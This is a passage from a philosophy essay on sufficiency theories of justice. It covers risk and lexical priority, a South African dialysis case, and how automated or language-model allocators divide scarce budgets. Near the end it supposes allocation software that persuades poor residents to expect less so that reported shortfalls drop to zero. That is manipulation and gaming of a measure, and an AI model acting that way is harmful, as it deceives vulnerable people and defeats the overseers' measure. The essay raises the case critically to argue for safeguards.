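A sufficientarian could avoid most of these costs by counting only shortfalls caused by low income. Widerquist thinks this is arbitrary. Crisp's own example is about relieving pain, and it makes no sense to give someone absolute priority if she lacks enough because she is poor but not if she is ill. Rawlsians can set illness aside more easily because they can present their principle as a way to divide the benefits of cooperation, while sufficiency is about how well people's lives go.

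Frankfurt could restrict his doctrine to income more easily than Crisp could, because Frankfurt's was only about money. But a doctrine that does not cover people who lack enough because of illness is not a complete theory of distribution. Widerquist adds that the restriction would make the negative thesis pointless, because a society that can give every healthy person enough income can justify doing so without denying that benefits above the threshold matter.

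Sufficientarians could also add a higher threshold and say that distribution stops mattering only above that one. Widerquist replies that the higher threshold would then become the maximum. Sufficientarians usually say that even large inequalities among well-off people do not matter, but on this view the best-off people would all end up exactly equal at the top threshold.

He also argues that the problem in the chocolates example would recur below the higher threshold. Benefits to people between the two levels still count, so enough small pleasures for them would outweigh pain relief for a few people below the minimum. A sufficientarian could prevent this by giving people below the minimum absolute priority over everyone above it, but then the minimum would become the maximum again.

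Some sufficientarians expect a threshold to reduce spending. In *The sufficiency theory of justice and the allocation of health resources*, Timmer (2024) argues that a health threshold can prevent a society from valuing health too highly, because improvements above it have little or no weight. He also warns that costs would "escalate uncontrollably" if the threshold were too high. If people below it had absolute priority, costs could escalate even with a moderate threshold, because there would always be another patient who was expensive to help. Timmer avoids this by allowing goods such as education to outweigh health in some cases.

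Widerquist similarly concludes that we have to give at least a little weight to small benefits above the threshold, as weighted sufficientarians do, and accept that chocolates for enough well-off people can sometimes outweigh pain relief for a few.

### Accepting the maximum

Widerquist also asks why a sufficientarian should want to avoid this implication. If consumption above the threshold does not matter to justice, she should be willing to give it all up to help people below it. He takes any reluctance as evidence that she does not fully accept her own view.

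A defender could agree and accept the maximum. She might say that a society should not make chocolates while it could relieve someone's agony, and that well-off people find this hard to accept because they would bear the loss. How much they would lose also depends on the threshold. If having enough means eighty years of high-quality life, as Crisp suggests, a society in which everyone had exactly enough would be a very pleasant place to live.

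This position is consistent, but with a threshold that high, much of the sacrifice would be for people who were already doing fairly well. It is also more demanding than utilitarianism, which would ask a rich person to give only while others gained more than she lost, a limit that absolute priority doesn't set.

Accepting the maximum would also mean giving up much of what Frankfurt wanted. He used the example of a forty-first unit of medicine to argue that some people may have more than enough while others have less, but absolute priority rules this out whenever the spare resources would help. Little inequality would remain above the threshold, so sufficientarians' indifference to it would have little practical effect.

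### When a shortfall is only a possibility

Most of the pedestrians a lower speed limit protects already have enough, and each faces only a tiny chance of being hit by a car and falling below the threshold. Crisp could therefore say that cutting the limit from 70 to 69 gives each pedestrian a trivial benefit, which his principle exempts from absolute priority. Widerquist answers that no accident is trivial to the people in it. Both points are correct, so a defender of absolute priority has to say how likely a shortfall must be before preventing it takes precedence.

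In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) raised this problem for theories that prohibit some acts regardless of the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If it is always wrong to kill someone who threatens others unintentionally, how sure must we be that he is doing it on purpose before shooting him? In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to any theory that gives one reason lexical priority over another. He considers three answers, which apply to sufficiency as follows.

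If reducing any chance of a shortfall took priority over everything else, tiny risks would use up every resource. Almost every decision makes it slightly more or less likely that someone will fall below the threshold, so other values would matter only when the options carried exactly the same risk of a shortfall. A town choosing where to hold a film festival would have to pick the cinema with marginally safer stairs, even if another had a much better screen.

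If absolute priority covered only shortfalls that are certain to occur, it would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is completely certain. There would then be little point in believing in it.

The third answer is a cutoff, such as 1%. A government may then take a risk below 1% if the benefits are large enough, but never a higher one. But permitted risks add up. Suppose a government can approve a hundred independent projects, each with a 0.9% chance of pushing someone below the threshold. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. Even two projects carry a joint risk of 1.8%, which is above the cutoff. Huemer thinks the cutoff conflicts with a plausible principle that if each of two actions is right whether or not we do the other, it should be right to do both.

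A defender could apply the cutoff to all the projects together, so that approving one makes it harder to approve the next. Huemer finds this plausible for two acts but not for large numbers of them. Suppose there is an absolute ban on punishing innocent people, with a 1% cutoff, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the cutoff. Even under this seemingly very cautious standard, courts that convicted a million people, each with a chance of innocence just under the limit, would almost certainly punish someone innocent. Applying the cutoff to all convictions together would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society. A government that counted all its roads, hospitals and power stations together would have the same problem.

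It is also unclear whose acts to count. If each jury had to include the risks taken by every earlier jury, juries would soon need to be almost certain of guilt to convict anyone. If jurors counted only their own past decisions, those who had served before might need stronger evidence than first-time jurors.

Another reply applies the cutoff to each individual. A government may not expose any one person to more than a 1% risk, but it may accept a much higher chance that someone will be harmed. This is the most promising way to keep both roads and absolute priority, since driving poses a much smaller risk to any one person than to society as a whole. Risks to the same person can still add up. Someone who faced a separate 0.9% risk every year for forty years would have about a 30% chance of harm.

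Huemer's main objection is that an individual cutoff for risk ignores how many people suffer. He sets the cutoff at 10% and imagines a soldier who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The cutoff forbids shooting the brother, because his risk is above 10%, but permits destroying a city, because each resident faces a risk of only 10%. A government could use an individual cutoff to limit the risk it imposes on any one person, but it would need another principle to take account of the number of victims.

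Other philosophers defend lexical priority. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends theories with moral constraints against the same kind of criticism, and proves possibility and impossibility results for different versions. A lexical theory could, for instance, ignore risks below some minimum size. That might spare the town from inspecting cinema stairs, but the theory's defenders would still have to say whether the minimum applied to single acts, to whole policies or to each person.

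Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a shortfall that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a shortfall with probability p can count with weight pW. A hundred risks of 0.9% then have a combined weight of 0.9W, whether a government considers them one by one or all together. W can be very large, so preventing shortfalls can still outweigh almost everything else, but some conveniences can outweigh some small risks.

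### A claim to dialysis in Durban

Courts face a similar problem when someone claims a right to treatment that the state says it cannot afford. Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed 41-year-old South African, had diabetes, heart disease and irreversible kidney failure. Regular dialysis would have prolonged his life. He paid for it privately until his money ran out, then asked the state-run Addington Hospital in Durban to treat him. When it refused, he went to court, relying on the constitutional right to life and the rule that "no one may be refused emergency medical treatment."

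In *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health* (1997), Chaskalson, the president of South Africa's Constitutional Court, wrote that the hospital had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition, and was using them for 85 patients when it should have had no more than about 60. People whose kidneys could recover got dialysis automatically. Those with irreversible kidney failure got it only if they were eligible for a transplant. Soobramoney was not eligible because of his heart disease and an earlier stroke. Only about 30% of patients with chronic kidney failure met the hospital's guidelines.

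The court unanimously rejected Soobramoney's claim. Chaskalson reasoned that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe, such as an accident, not an incurable condition that requires treatment two or three times a week. His claim therefore came under the general right to health care, which the constitution requires the state to fulfill only "within its available resources." The province had already overspent its health budget. Nobody had suggested that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them unfairly, and the court was reluctant to interfere with rational decisions that politicians and doctors had made in good faith.

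Part of the case resembles Frankfurt's scarce medicine, because the other patients also needed dialysis to stay alive. The hospital's specialist said admitting Soobramoney would put some of them at risk. Giving people without enough absolute priority over people who have enough would not have helped the hospital choose which of its patients to treat. Chaskalson approved of the guidelines because they let the hospital help more people and concentrate on those it could cure.

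Soobramoney's lawyers also argued that the state should find more money, which raises Widerquist's problem. Treating one patient twice a week cost about 60,000 rand a year. The hospital was treating 85 patients on machines and about 130 with another form of dialysis. If these 215 made up the eligible 30%, roughly 500 others needed treatment, and their care would have cost about 30 million rand a year, or 45 million at three sessions a week. This rough estimate leaves out the price of new machines, but it is small compared with the 700 million rand the province expected to overspend that year.

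Dialysis alone might therefore have been affordable. The court's stronger argument was that the state would have to treat everyone in Soobramoney's position, and that extending the principle to all expensive treatments and drugs would take money from other needs. As with the speed limit, each claim may look affordable when a court considers it alone. In a concurring opinion, Albie Sachs went further and argued that rationing life-prolonging treatment is integral to a human rights approach to health care.

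A defender of absolute priority could still say that the court accepted a budget it should have questioned. Chaskalson himself noted South Africa's great disparities in wealth and admitted that a wealthy man could have bought the treatment. As long as some South Africans had more than enough, Crisp's principle would have required the state to look for money beyond its existing health budget. But judges may have good reasons to leave taxes and budgets to elected politicians, even if the politicians are wrong about what justice requires.

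A right that depends on available resources can also become too weak. If "available" means whatever a government has chosen to spend, the government can satisfy the right by spending very little. Scott and Alston argue in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context* that the judgment would be problematic if courts repeated its reasoning in later cases.

The court could leave the right to emergency treatment without an explicit budget limit partly because it interpreted the right narrowly. A hospital may not turn away an accident victim it is able to treat, but the right does not oblige the state to build enough hospitals for everyone. A society can afford this unconditional floor because it guarantees only access to help that already exists. An unconditional promise to bring everyone up to a level of health would have no such limit.

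## An automated allocator with a fixed budget

Addington Hospital could revise its guidelines, and judges could ask whether they were reasonable. An office that lets software divide its budget has to settle more in advance, including whether to minimize the number of people below the threshold or their total shortfall, and how much a gain above the threshold is worth. The software may then repeat a bad choice thousands of times before anyone notices. If the office uses a language model instead, it may not know which rule the model is applying.

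### Sufficiency as a formula

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) translates five theories of justice into rules for software that makes or guides decisions about people. Under the rule for sufficiency, an agency gives someone a resource if and only if she would otherwise have less than the threshold. An employment agency, for example, would offer its support programs to jobseekers whose resources fall below a set level.

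This rule determines who is eligible, but not whom to help when eligible people outnumber places. Since Kuppler and colleagues assume that resources are scarce, the agency would still have to choose between counting how many people are below the threshold and measuring how far below it they are.

They also compare these theories with common fairness metrics and find that no existing metric for decisions captures sufficiency. One standard metric is called "sufficiency", but it concerns predictions. It requires that people who receive the same prediction be equally likely to turn out as predicted, whichever group they belong to, so an office could satisfy it without knowing whether anybody had enough.

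Kuppler and colleagues want software to predict people's situations as accurately as possible, even when the predictions reflect an injustice. If discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, a model whose predictions leave this out will stop the agency from giving women more support. They think the agency should correct the injustice through its rule for allocating help. This is good advice for a sufficientarian, whose rule only works with accurate estimates of how much people have.

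Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, write sufficiency as three formulas. Let u be a person's level and t the threshold:

- Full sufficiency: u > t for every person
- Share with enough: the fraction of the population with u > t
- Equal shares: the fraction with u > t is the same in every group, such as men and women

The equal-shares formula tests for bias between groups. If 90% of men and 90% of women fall below the threshold, the shares are equal and the software passes. Hertweck and colleagues describe an even worse case, in which only 1% of the population has enough, and the opposite problem, in which 95% have enough but the other 5% are the whole of one group. They explicitly warn against using equal shares as the definition of sufficiency, and conclude that an office needs to check both how many people have enough and whether some groups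 fall short more often.

They also reject requiring each group's average to be above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, and a group has 95 people at 99 and five at 200. The average is about 104, although 95% of the group does not have enough.

Requiring equal shares can also lead to leveling down, because an office could comply by pushing people in the better-off group below the threshold. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an alternative from Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who would require a minimum level for every group. An office might have to ensure, for example, that at least 90% of each group has enough. This removes the reason to level down, but it still counts only how many people have enough. Hertweck and colleagues defend this kind of headcount with the example of a medicine that works only if the patient takes a whole pill, which resembles Frankfurt's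 case. If half a pill relieved half the pain, their formulas would have the usual faults of a headcount rule.

### How language models divide scarce goods

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each allocate tasks in a small simulated community. Each model assigned tasks one at a time to 12 recipients of unequal ability, in 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. The researchers treated the number of tasks a recipient received as its welfare. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, and efficiency as successful answers divided by cost, then multiplied the two for an overall score.

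Most models concentrated the tasks on a few recipients. Their overall scores ranged from 17.97, for GPT-5-High, to 30.13, for a version of DeepSeek-V3. A simple rule that always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.46, and even random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. However, the score is a poor guide to justice, because a rule based only on efficiency scored 31.24, higher than every model, despite a fairness of only 0.25.

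The experiment included no floor. The recipients were smaller language models, so nobody was in need, and a Gini coefficient cannot show whether people have enough, since it would be perfect even if all 12 received equally little. The models' behavior also changed easily, which is the more useful finding. Prompts that threatened penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Newer models have since replaced these, but an office that relied on a prompt to protect its poorest residents would need to check that other instructions did not weaken it.

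Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked language models to judge their own shares and compared the answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same questions. In a typical question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model, as one of the pirates, says whether its share is acceptable. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time, but they kept their share only 31% of the time when asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the comparison, the figures were 30% and 26%.

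Han and colleagues asked models whether their share of a treasure was acceptable, and examined the reasoning of three. When these three knew only what was in their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the treasure. That does not test whether the share is enough, since a quarter of a small treasure may be too little to live on and a tenth of a huge one may be plenty. When asked about swapping, the same models mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division already left nobody with a reason to envy anyone else. Han and colleagues therefore advise designers to treat the question as part of the system and to make the model report which criterion it used. They did not test judgments about need, so their results do not show whether a model would apply a sufficiency threshold if given one.

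*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divide goods that cannot be split. Both sometimes threw away an item that no one valued much, because giving it to anyone would have caused envy. This is leveling down on a small scale. A sufficientarian would object if the item could have helped someone who did not have enough.

### Policies that software learns from data

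*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error but must give every group at least a minimum average reward. In a small simulated world, it quickly met a minimum of 0.04 for all groups. Raising the minimum reduced the total reward, until every group received the same average. The experiment shows that designers can impose a hard floor and measure the resulting loss in total reward. But this floor applies to group averages, so a group can meet it while some of its members have very little.

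A floor may also protect people who least need it. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, considers a requirement that a group with little poverty benefit at least as much as it would under the policy with the highest total benefit. With this guarantee, a fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% instead of 20%, and it left a larger disparity between groups than one without the guarantee. The floor depended on what the group would otherwise have received, which has no particular connection to what its members need.

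*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) provides the closest example to a sufficientarian allocator. Using household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, the study trains software to decide how much cash each household should receive. The software has no access to a household's consumption, so it uses signs of living standards that officials can check, such as housing materials. The study uses the World Bank's former poverty line of $2.15 a day and compares policies that minimize the poverty rate (a headcount) with policies that minimize the poverty gap (a total shortfall).

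It includes a proof that, when software can only estimate who is poor, policies based on the headcount will in some populations send extra money to better-off households before poorer ones, while policies based on the gap never will. This uncertainty also leads a policy that minimizes total shortfall to give the worse off some of the priority they would otherwise lack. In the earlier example, with a threshold of $30 a day, a dollar reduced total shortfall equally whether it went to Mina, who had $2, or Tom, who had $29. But if the software is 99% sure that Mina is below the line and only 60% sure about Tom, an extra dollar reduces the expected shortfall by 99 cents if it goes to Mina and 60 cents if it goes to Tom.

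In these data, reducing the headcount costs at least as much with the headcount policies as with the gap policies, probably because the best headcount policy is harder to learn. If this holds elsewhere, even an office that only wanted a low poverty rate would have no reason to use the headcount rule. The results are estimates from surveys, though, and nobody has run these policies on real households.

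### Four people and one program

In this invented example, the allocator's choice depends heavily on the rule it follows. A city's software scores residents' standard of living, and 100 is enough. Asha has 20, Bruno 60, Celia 95 and Dmitri 110. The city can afford one of four programs, each helping one person. The last column of the table uses the illustrative curve for Shields's shift thesis, on which the weight of a unit falls steadily up to the threshold and more slowly above it.

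| Program | Gain | People below 100 | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall | Value on the shift curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 125 | 8,025 | 0 |
| Asha to 40 | 20 | 3 | 105 | 5,225 | 82 |
| Bruno to 90 | 30 | 3 | 95 | 6,525 | 82.5 |
| Celia to 100 | 5 | 2 | 120 | 8,000 | 10.4 |
| Dmitri to 200 | 90 | 3 | 125 | 8,025 | 155.3 |

Each program is best by a different measure. Celia gains the least, but only her program reduces the number of people without enough. Bruno's program leaves the smallest total shortfall, Asha's leaves the smallest squared shortfall, and Dmitri's adds the most units.

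Now suppose each unit below the threshold counts k times as much as a unit above it. Bruno's program is then worth 30k and Dmitri's 90, so the city should help Bruno if k is more than 3 and Dmitri if k is less than 3. Because this rule gives every unit below the threshold the same weight, Asha's program is worth only 20k and always ranks below Bruno's.

On the shift curve, Dmitri's program is worth nearly twice as much as any other. Each unit he gains counts for less, but he gains three times as many as Bruno. So a designer who promises only that reasons change at the threshold has not promised to protect anyone below it. A steeper curve could favor Asha or Bruno, but the shift thesis does not require one.

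Absolute priority rules out Dmitri. The city must still choose among the other three, and the choice depends on how it measures falling short of the threshold.

The example also shows what is wrong with guiding decisions by whether an equal share of each group has enough. Suppose Asha and Celia belong to one ethnic group, and Bruno and Dmitri to another. At present nobody in Asha's group has enough, while half of Bruno's group does. The city could make the shares equal by giving Celia enough, but it could also do so by taking 11 units from Dmitri, which would leave nobody in either group with enough.

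### If the threshold is in the wrong place

If the threshold is 90 instead of 100, Celia already has enough, so the headcount rule favors Bruno. The two shortfall measures still favor Bruno and Asha respectively. The next table shows the thresholds at which each measure favors each person.

| Measure | Asha | Bruno | Celia | Dmitri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 20 to 40 | 60 to 90 | 95 to 100 | 110 to 200 |
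| Total shortfall | 20 to 80 | 80 to 140 | never | over 140 |
| Squared shortfall | 20 to 165 | 165 to 195 | never | over 195 |

A city could therefore justify any of the four programs under the headcount rule by choosing a convenient threshold. At some thresholds, such as 92 or 105, no program changes the count, so the rule does not help the city choose. The squared shortfall rule depends much less on the threshold, favoring Asha at every value from just above 20 to 165.

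Raising the threshold can harm the people it should protect, even though it may look cautious. If the city raised it from 100 to 150, minimizing total shortfall would favor Dmitri instead of Bruno. Han and colleagues write similarly about fairness standards, "A stricter rule is not a safer one." A model that requires perfect fairness may reject a compromise that the people concerned would have accepted.

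A mistake about the threshold is more serious if people below it have absolute priority. If the city sets the threshold at 100 when the right level is 50, Bruno's smallest gain outweighs anything the city could do for Dmitri, even though both already have enough. With weighted priority, the same mistake would make Bruno's claim only somewhat too strong. But the result would then also depend on the weight k, which can be wrong too. The city would help Dmitri if k were 2.9 and Bruno if it were 3.1.

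The choice of line also changes how much money is needed. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that moving from the $2.15 line to the Bank's new $3.00 line raises the cost of the cash transfers by 64%. An office with a fixed budget could not cover the increase, so it would have to leave more people below the line or give each recipient less.

### If the software is wrong about people

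The software will also make mistakes about individuals. Household surveys typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so the software must estimate almost everyone's living standards from other facts. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% would cost $211 billion a year in the countries it covers. This is 4.0 times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost if officials knew every household's exact consumption. Surveys may also miss many refugees and displaced people, who could be among those furthest below the line.

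The headcount rule is the most sensitive to small errors. If Celia's real level is 94 instead of 95, her 5 units bring her only to 99, and the city spends its whole budget without giving anyone enough. The choice of Asha under squared shortfall is less sensitive, because the software would have to overstate her level by more than 32 units before Bruno's program looked better.

Squared shortfall is more vulnerable when a record is far too low. Suppose a clerk enters 10 for someone who has 60, and a program would give her 15 units. On paper, her program reduces squared shortfall by 2,475, compared with 1,500 for Bruno's, although Bruno would gain twice as much. In a large population, the lowest recorded levels will include many such mistakes, so staff should check the most extreme records before the software acts on them.

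Absolute priority also brings back Huemer's problem of tiny risks, because it is rarely certain that anyone has enough. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* assumes that every household, however prosperous it looks, has some chance of being poor. Suppose a safety measure would reduce by one in a million the chance that someone falls from 100 to 20. On average, it would prevent a shortfall of 0.00008 units. A hard floor with no exceptions puts this measure before Dmitri's 90 units, while a weighted rule does so only if k is more than 1,125,000.

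The city could ignore chances below some cutoff, but ignored risks add up, and an automated system makes this worse because it can take so many small decisions. The city would need to limit both the total risk its software accepts over a year and the risk the software imposes on any one person.

Some people will stay below the threshold whatever the city does. Suppose Emil has 5, and each program for him would cost the entire budget and add 1 unit. The headcount rule would never help him. Under a hard floor with total shortfall, Asha, Bruno and Celia would come first, because each would gain more. With squared shortfall, Emil would come before Celia, since his 1 unit reduces it by 189 and her 5 units by only 25. Once Asha, Bruno and Celia all had enough, the city would have to keep spending everything on Emil under either measure, which is Widerquist's problem with a single patient. Under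 a weighted rule, Emil would come before Dmitri only if k were over 90. The city could keep the hard floor and refuse to pay more than a fixed amount for each unit of benefit, but that limit would in effect be a weight, because it would treat some gains below the threshold as not worth their cost.

### If someone manipulates the measure

People may exaggerate their needs if they know how the software works. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* therefore leaves out facts that officials would find hard to verify, such as total income and whether a family has enough food. These are among the most direct signs of poverty, so making the measure harder to manipulate also makes it less accurate. If the software decides only by where people live, they have fewer ways to manipulate it, but the cost rises by 45%. The study also mentions Indonesian research that found little evidence that eligibility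 rules had distorted what people consumed, so the danger may sometimes be smaller than officials expect.

Officials who have to improve their department's headcount will look for people like Celia, as the Chicago schools did. They could also lower the threshold to 95 and report that one more person has enough, without helping anyone.

The most worrying kind of manipulation changes people's attitudes. Suppose the city measures sufficiency by asking residents whether they are content, and the software can choose messages as well as programs. For the price of one program, it could send Asha, Bruno and Celia messages persuading them to expect less, so that each reports a level of 100. This would reduce the headcount, the total shortfall and the squared shortfall to zero. It would add 125 units to the reported total, compared with 90 for Dmitri's program, and have by far the highest value on the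 shift curve. Under every rule, the software would choose the messages, though Asha would be no better fed or housed.

No formula for adding up shortfalls can prevent this, because the fault is in what the city measures. The city could measure things that do not depend on attitudes, such as nutrition, housing and health, and prohibit the software from trying to change what people report. It should also have people outside the department visit some residents to check. Frankfurt could say that Asha is not reasonably content, but software that has only her answers cannot detect this.

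### When everyone has enough

Suppose Asha, Bruno and Celia all reach 100, and Dmitri still has 110. The headcount and both shortfall measures are now zero and will stay there whatever the city funds. Chambers and Ye note this extreme case in their formal theory, where the headcount rule ranks all distributions equally if everyone's share counts as enough. A philosopher may accept this result, but software still has to produce an answer. Unless its designers add another rule, it might give the money to whoever comes first in the file.

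The weighted rule now favors whoever gains most, though the shift curve still gives some priority to the worse off. If the city could give 20 units to either Asha or Dmitri, her program would be worth 39 and his 38. But if Dmitri could gain 90 units and Asha only 20, he would again come first by a wide margin. A city that cared about equality at this stage would need to add a separate rule for it.

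### A hard floor or a weighted one

The best argument for a hard floor is that people can predict and check it. If the city may not fund Dmitri while it could still help someone below the threshold, an auditor can find a violation by looking at a single decision. To check a weighted decision, the auditor must review the weights and the estimated benefits of every option.

A hard floor is also difficult to get around with exaggerated claims. Suppose k is 4, so Bruno's program is worth 120. A company that sells Dmitri's program could win the contract by claiming that he would gain 121 units instead of 90. Under a hard floor, no claim about Dmitri's benefit would be enough. The floor would also protect Bruno from honest errors, because software that picks the highest estimated benefit from thousands of programs will often pick one it has overestimated. These are inferences from how the rules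 work, and the company could still lobby for a higher threshold or try to get Dmitri's score lowered.

In return, a hard floor requires human overseers to make careful decisions before the software starts. They would have to choose a threshold low enough to justify absolute priority and a measure that is hard to manipulate. They would also have to decide which small risks to ignore, when a case like Emil's becomes too expensive, and what to do once everyone has enough. Someone would still need the authority to stop the software when the floor led to an absurd result. If that person could make exceptions freely, companies would bargain with her instead, so she should have to publish each exception and her reason for it.

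A weighted floor is less sensitive to small errors in the threshold or in someone's record. It also lets the city account for tiny risks without using up the budget on them, and spend a moderate amount on Emil without giving him everything. This makes it more suitable for software that has to estimate most of its information about people.

But how much a weighted floor protects people depends on its weights, and a resident cannot easily tell whether k should be 2 or 20. The overseers would have to choose k in public and test it on cases where they already agree on the answer. They should also prevent the department from changing it to suit a particular decision. For each decision, the software should report the runner-up and how large a change in k or in the estimates would have reversed the result. If a program wins as narrowly as Bruno's beats Asha's on the shift curve, a person should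 make the choice. Overseers who review only close calls would still miss a wrong weight that made every result look clear.

The city could also combine the two by reserving part of its budget, say 70%, for people below the threshold. It could divide this money by squared shortfall and use a weighted rule for the rest. The city could not spend the reserve on Dmitri's program, and Emil's needs could not absorb the whole budget. But the reserve would guarantee only an amount of spending, and some people might still not have enough. The overseers would have to review the percentage regularly, since a reserve that was generous one year could be far too small after a recession.
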